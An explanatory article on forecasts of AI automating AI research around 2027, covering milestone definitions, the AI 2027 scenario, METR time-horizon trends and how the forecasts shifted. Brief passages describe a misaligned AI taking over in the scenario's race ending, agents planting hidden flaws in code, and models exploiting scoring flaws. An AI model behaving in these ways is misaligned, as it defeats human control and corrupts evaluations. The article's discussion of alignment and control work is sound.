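# Short AI timelines around 2027 and the weighing of near-term and long-run AI risks

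## What a 2027 forecast claims and what near-term and long-run risks are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. A short timeline predicts transformative AI within a few years. Scientists have speculated for decades about machines that improve themselves, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, several forecasters concluded that AI could take over that research during 2027.

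Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their largest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. A few days earlier, Cotra (2026) had pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report.

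If AI might automate its own research within about a year, the possible priorities include the harms that AI already causes, laws and treaties, research into making AI safe, and ways to contain an AI system that is not safe. Deciding which should come first requires some care about what a forecaster who names 2027 expects to happen then, and how likely they think it is.

### Four milestones

Many discussions use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary so much that two people who give the same date for AGI may expect quite different things. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the term with narrower milestones, each with its own test. Four of these milestones, listed here from easiest to hardest, recur in forecasts for 2027.

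The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 model uses a similar test. An AI passes if a leading present-day company that replaced all its human coders with the AI would work as fast as it would with the coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the company's computing power.

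Besides writing code, AI research involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has this skill. Lifland and colleagues place the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The formal test requires the AI, using 1% of the company's computing power, to match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best. Both the AC and SAR tests compare AI with people working without AI, so a company whose AI passes either test might still gain something from keeping its staff.

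The remaining two milestones concern ability across all fields, not only AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. It need not do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies.

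Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the superintelligence and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. It measures these gaps in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence must be eight above the best human, or twelve above the median. No human population could provide a direct comparison at that level, so this precise definition is hard to apply. The group also concedes that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

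The choice of milestone can move a forecast by years, even when everyone is talking about AI that automates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned in April that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. To show how, Cotra considered what would happen to AI research if all the humans left:

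- At *adequacy*, the machines could make some progress on their own, however slow and wasteful. Cotra expected this within a couple of years and would not have been greatly surprised to learn that it had already happened.
- At *parity*, losing the AI would slow research more than losing the humans. Cotra thought this might follow a couple of years after adequacy.
- At *supremacy*, research would go faster without the humans, as already happens in chess, where a human partner only uses up resources. Cotra guessed that this would come within another year.

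"AI can do AI research without us" could therefore refer to something that had perhaps already happened by April 2026, or to something about five years away at that point. The date also depends on the sector. Cotra's median for parity at the time was early 2030 in AI research but mid-2032 in AI production, which covers the chip factories, power plants and other industry that AI runs on. These figures predate the evidence of November, but the spread between the definitions does not depend on that evidence.

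### Why 2027 can be the likeliest year and still be unlikely

Even with the milestone fixed, a timeline is a probability distribution over years. A single date summarizes that distribution, and different summaries of it can be years apart, as the hypothetical forecast below shows.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
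| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 23% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The median is later because AI cannot arrive in the past but could take decades, which skews the distribution to the right. Someone with these beliefs could name 2027 as the most likely year and still give odds of four to one against arrival in that year.

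Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. The range from his 10th to 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so his forecast gave a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside that range.

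The best-known source of the 2027 date is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario where AI automates its own research that year. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out, while the mode stayed at 2027.

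The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several newspapers compared the group's old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, to the end of 2030 by January 2026. But part of the reported delay was only the gap between a mode and a median, which would have existed even if nobody had changed their mind.

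Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues wrote that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and added that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments paused or paced frontier development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, short of a full pause.

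Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 25% chance that somebody slows it enough to rule out 2027. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. If another forecaster gives an overall probability of 45%, the two may not disagree. The conditional figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what to expect if nobody acts.

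### From a capability to its consequences

Much of the concern about 2027 is about what would follow a SAR, because a company that has one can have it work on building a better one. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that succeeds it and progress leads to further progress. Mowshowitz does not expect it to start at a single identifiable moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and the pace still rising. Takeoff is the period between AI that matches humans and AI that far exceeds them, and its speed is disputed. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, some runs went from a SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalled and needed more computing power to continue. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028,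 which would be less than a year after a SAR if the SAR came first in 2027.

None of this establishes when the world would change or when it would be too late to change course. Mowshowitz lists several things people may mean by "timelines", and three matter most for setting priorities: the time until a system with some capability exists, the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.

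An AI capability can arrive long before its effects do. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from realistic tasks in many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. Newer models have since overtaken both, but AI's economic effects were still muted when these two were current. Epoch AI thinks this is because the benchmark does not fully reflect what the jobs involve, though another possible explanation is that firms take time to adopt new tools. If Epoch AI is right, the capability itself was further off than the scores suggested, and a forecaster who used the benchmark as the milestone would have declared it reached too early.

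The point of no return is harder to date, because it could pass without anyone noticing. In the AI 2027 scenario, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. The chance to prevent this would presumably close well before 2030, though the summary gives no date. Forecasters have not always distinguished these milestones. In the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, the November 2020 entry is a forecast of the point of no return, and the November 2023 entry is a forecast of when remote jobs will be automated.

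For planning, Forethought prefers a threshold based on consequences, namely AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the global rate of technological progress. Its reason is that events are likely to disrupt plans that mature after that point, so most plans need to produce results before it. Estimating this deadline from a SAR forecast requires further assumptions about takeoff and how quickly AI spreads.

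### Near-term and long-run risks

Near-term risk usually means harm from AI that exists or soon will, such as fraud with cloned voices or bias in software that screens job applicants. Long-run risk usually means harm from much more capable future AI. Astral Codex Ten sketches two endings for the AI 2027 scenario that illustrate long-run risk. In one, humans lose control to AI systems that no longer need them. In the other, the AI does as its developers intend, and power ends up with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

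The difference between those endings is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is misaligned. Suppose a company has AI agents write the code for its next model. Alignment work would try to produce agents that do not plant hidden flaws in that code. In case they do, control work would restrict what the agents can access, check their changes and keep a way to shut them down. Neither would prevent the second ending, in which the AI serves its owners faithfully and the problem is that it has so few owners.

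The labels "near-term" and "long-run" combine a date with a kind of harm. This causes little confusion for someone who expects superintelligence in 2060, because the harms of much more capable AI would come long after today's fraud and bias. On a 2027 forecast, the kind of harm is no longer a reliable guide to its date. Loss of control, usually classed as a long-run risk, might be a year or two away, while job losses, usually classed as near-term, could spread over a decade as firms adopt AI one after another. Someone who wants to deal with near-term risks first because they will come first is therefore assuming a fairly long timeline.

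## Where the 2027 date came from and how it has moved

According to the AI Futures Project's forecast history, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018. It dropped from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022, after he joined OpenAI, and stayed there until early 2025. The 2027 date reached many more people in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. More computing power and better algorithms had taken the field from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, and he expected a similar jump in the next four.

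Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. In it, he described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks through a computer, as a remote employee does. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

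Anthropic later used stronger wording. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for the AI action plan, the company wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post announcing the recommendations, it wrote "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to Amodei's essay, which had made a weaker claim. Anthropic also wrote in the submission that someone would build the technology during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. These statements imply quite different probabilities, and Anthropic gave no number for any of them.

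### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to define the prediction precisely in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that can do AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers. It could also do nearly all of a typical company's remote scientific work in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. On his reading, the prediction has failed if AI is obviously incapable of all this at the start of July 2027. He expected AI research to be the easiest part to judge, at least for employees of AI companies.

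A test in mid-2027 comes too late to help anyone prepare, so Greenblatt looked for earlier ones. One was Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed this had not come true, though the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% when it was probably writing most of the code they committed.

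Lacking other predictions from Anthropic, Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, using the sequence of events in the AI 2027 scenario but shortening it to about 60% of its length. A twofold speed-up here means that AI is as valuable to the company as making all its research engineers work twice as fast.

| Date | What Greenblatt thought a March 2027 arrival would require |
|---|---|
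| October 2025 | Research engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully or virtually fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully or virtually fully automates AI research |
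| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected the world of December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast, and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The main reason was that measured trends were much slower than the trend in the table. If METR's trend for software tasks continued, AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, and METR's tasks are easier to check than much of the work inside an AI company.

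Greenblatt also doubted that powerful AI would follow soon after AI learned to do most engineering. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating all of them, and the last few skills needed for full automation may be unusually hard to train. Even after engineering was fully automated, Greenblatt thought powerful AI might take another one to four years. Making engineers ten times as fast might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster, because it would not speed up everything else.

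The 6% estimate now looks too low, given the evidence from November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt had associated that gain with a tenfold speed-up of engineers. If his conversion is even roughly right, Anthropic was well ahead of the 1.75-fold engineering speed-up he expected, and much closer to the timeline in the table. The comparison is loose, because AI may have helped with parts of research other than engineering, and Anthropic's prediction could still fail in July 2027.

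### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI set dates too, but for narrower milestones. In an autumn 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called these internal goals and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

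OpenAI reached the first goal on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a modest standard, well short of an Automated Coder. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Researchers still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

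OpenAI's second goal, now set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can work under human supervision. A system could meet this goal without being a SAR, since it would not have to outperform the best human researchers or make them unnecessary. The 2028 date is therefore compatible with a fairly wide range of views about when AI research will run without people.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, turned the date into a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and most people have little use for them. Specialised coding agents, however, begin to change programmers' work. OpenBrain then builds enormous datacentres and trains Agent-1 with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. The company concentrates on AI that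 is good at AI research, because automating any part of that research helps it build the next system sooner.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which coding agents improve through 2026 and become good enough in early 2027 to speed up research substantially. Agent-2, a model built by the fictional company OpenBrain, trains continuously, and by March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

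In the story, the US government begins working with the AI companies in early 2027 much as it does with defence contractors, perhaps after seeing what the AI could do in cyberwarfare. China steals the leading American model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with enough chips run the model. The theft keeps China nearly level with the US, and in the arms race that follows, both countries cut corners on safety and keep automating despite public objections.

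The story splits in two when OpenBrain finds evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the AI, which eventually takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and successfully rebuilds its AI in a form people can oversee, which leaves a small group of people in charge of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending without aiming for a particular outcome, then added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better from roughly the same premises.

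They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP about the scenario, Eli Lifland said the team had tried to choose the most likely option on the major questions but had to make up many details that were individually unlikely. Speaking from memory, he put the probability of the particular goals that the AI develops at perhaps 10% or 20%. Nobody on the team expected the story to come true as written.

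Building a scenario by choosing the most likely next step each time can also make it end too early. Suppose a scenario has four stages, each of which will most likely take six months but could take longer, so the average is ten. Adding the most likely durations gives 24 months. If the durations follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed distribution, the most likely total is 36 months, because at least one stage will probably run late. Kokotajlo and colleagues had separate forecasts to check their scenario against, so any error may have been smaller, but this effect is still a reason to trust the order of events in a scenario more than its dates.

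Kokotajlo's median at publication was already 2028. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to an AC but somewhat more demanding, and 2031 for AGI. The two versions of the timelines model that accompanied the scenario gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland went later to allow for the possibility that the model was wrong. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, also had a median later than 2027. He suggested on Astral Codex Ten that the scenario be read as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. He admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

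### How the authors' dates moved

The table groups the authors' later forecasts by milestone. Dates are medians unless the entry gives a probability.

| Milestone | When given | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 |
| AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 |
| AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | November 2025 | Kokotajlo | "around 2030" |
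| AGI, in the sense of TED-AI | November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Each about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | All authors of that update | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AC | December 2025 | Lifland | Mid-2032 |
| AC | January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
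| AC | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| AC | April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 |
| AC | August 2026 | Halstead | January 2029 |
| AC | August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 |
| SAR | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | 50% chance before 2029 |
| SAR | November 2026 | All authors of that update | Likely in 2027 |

Much of the delay in forecasts during 2025 came from corrections to the forecasting models rather than from disappointing AI progress. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the original timelines model and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The project attributed most of that shift to a better treatment of how much AI would speed up research before it could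 do all the coding, and a smaller part to new evidence.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its dates in response to new evidence. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. The project had assumed that this horizon doubled every five and a half months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland changed his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change rested on his judgement of a single model, which shows how much these forecasts still depend on intuition.

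By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they felt more confident because three ways of forecasting an AC gave similar answers. Their uncertainty was still very wide, with Lifland's 10th percentile for an AC at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic brought the forecasts for a SAR forward to 2027.

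Some of the rows also rest on different assumptions. In August the authors made explicit that their forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Until then they had not thought much about whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, and some had assumed one thing while their documentation implied the other. This probably matters little for the large shifts, but it could explain a change of a few months between early and late 2026.

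### The complaint about the title

When the December 2025 model came out, one reader told the AI Futures Project that the headline was a delay from 2027 to 2031, and that they trusted the group less after such a drastic change. Many people had reason to make the same mistake, because the scenario had a year in its title and a month on many of its chapters, and it described itself as the authors' best guess about what the future might look like.

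Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that the authors had given later medians from the start, which the record supports. But the authors conceded that they had not displayed those medians very prominently, and they added a clarifying note only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. A title naming the most likely year was always going to reach more people than a caveat about medians. The new model's website added to the confusion because it showed results with Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers mistook them for Kokotajlo's. The group has since changed the default.

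### Grading the predictions for 2025

People can check a detailed scenario along the way, which is an advantage over a bare date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events so far. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They then combined the results by category, so that the many predictions about computing power would not dominate, and got an overall pace of roughly 65%. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75%.

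The story begins in April 2025 and has AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after the start, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual measures varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, but probably no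 company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was harder to score because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model the graph was supposed to show. Most of the descriptive predictions also came true, including the unreliable personal assistants and the growing use of coding agents, though the leading American companies turned out to be much closer together than in the scenario.

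With more data, the authors raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method. They also acknowledged that the story's predictions for mid-2026 had been less accurate, since there was no sign that China had merged its AI companies into a national effort.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction, while the most important number was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. On that measure the team had given itself only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point than the team had believed when it wrote the scenario. If the team had first thought that AI was adding 10% to the speed of research in April 2025, and later decided that it had been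 adding only 2%, a rise to 12% would be a gain of ten points but only two points above the original baseline. The low score is evidence that the team misjudged the level of uplift in 2025, but not that it misjudged the trend. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario.

AI 2027's accuracy about 2025 cannot settle whether its later predictions are right. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI 2027 tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap afterwards, and that the first could come true without the second. The blog argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something slower and messier make much the same predictions until AI is already very capable. Lifland thought this was overstated. He expected some evidence for one view or the other before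 then, but thought it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that people would not change their minds until the evidence was unmistakable.

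## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can finish

Many forecasts of automated AI research start from METR's time horizon, because it has grown at a fairly steady rate for years and is easy to extrapolate. The forecast date depends mostly on how fast the horizon grows and how long a task AI must be able to finish before it can take over research, and people disagree about both.

### How METR measures a time horizon

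METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A single very slow attempt distorts this less than it would distort an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its testers took when checking the task.

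METR then runs the model six times on each task. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If *t* is the time a human needs and *H* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

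The chance of success is one half at *t* = *H*, and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that when METR first tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On this curve GPT-5 would complete about 13% of tasks that take a person 23 hours, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could change the result.

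In a January note, METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

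METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor, unfamiliar with the project, could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. In March 2025 it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

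METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks in its test set from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for the period since 2024 from 109 to 89. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new tasks and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter, which steepened the line between them. The choice of tasks can therefore affect the trend as well as the individual scores.

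| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
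| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On 14 January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 (the last row) came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and with more than twice its horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

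Cotra relied more on the individual results than on the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. The task set had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When a model can solve nearly all the tasks in a test, the test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, which is why the upper end of the interval reached 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

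On 20 November, METR released a harder set of tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks are much longer and some are more open-ended. Drawing on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of the March guess, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

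This growth rate might not last. Companies have recently relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget only while that share is small. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by then.

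### Extending the line

Suppose AI could automate research once it can do tasks that take a person a full work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it must grow 167-fold, which is 7.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 27 months, until spring 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it takes 52 months, until spring 2030.

The table repeats the calculation starting from 40 hours in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out somewhat before METR's update, so each date could be slightly earlier.

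| Length of task needed | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The newer measurement hardly changes the date for year-long tasks, but the choice of target and the required success rate both matter a great deal. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was about five and a half times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% success adds two and a half doublings, which would delay year-long tasks until spring 2029 even at the faster rate.

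Errors in the starting point affect the forecast less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

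If the trend simply continues, AI will therefore reach only month-long tasks in 2027. Someone who uses the trend to predict automated research that year must believe either that month-long tasks are enough or that growth will speed up further. The original AI 2027 model allowed for both.

### How the AI 2027 model turned the trend into a date

The model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, and its main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who later contributed to METR's November update. In the simpler of its two methods, they started in early 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years to allow for the differences between METR's tidy tasks and real work. They added a few months for the coder to become cheap enough to use,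 and shortened the total because AI would speed up research along the way. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a probability distribution over dates.

Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the faster case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

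4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite near the end of 2028, and any finite threshold falls before then. Treating a month as 167 working hours, and leaving out the other adjustments, the two thresholds give these waiting times:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
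|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The longer threshold delays the superhuman coder by more than two years with ordinary exponential growth, but by only about eight months on the faster curve. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed curve, and assuming the faster one made a serious disagreement about what AI must be able to do look unimportant.

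A computational physicist who worked through the code in mid-2025 criticised the model at length, and this curve in particular. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% as exact in every run, though few other numbers affected the result as much. The starting data hardly mattered on the faster curve. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, so the full model was somewhat sensitive to the starting horizon, but a forecast presented as an extrapolation from data should change more when its starting point changes that much.

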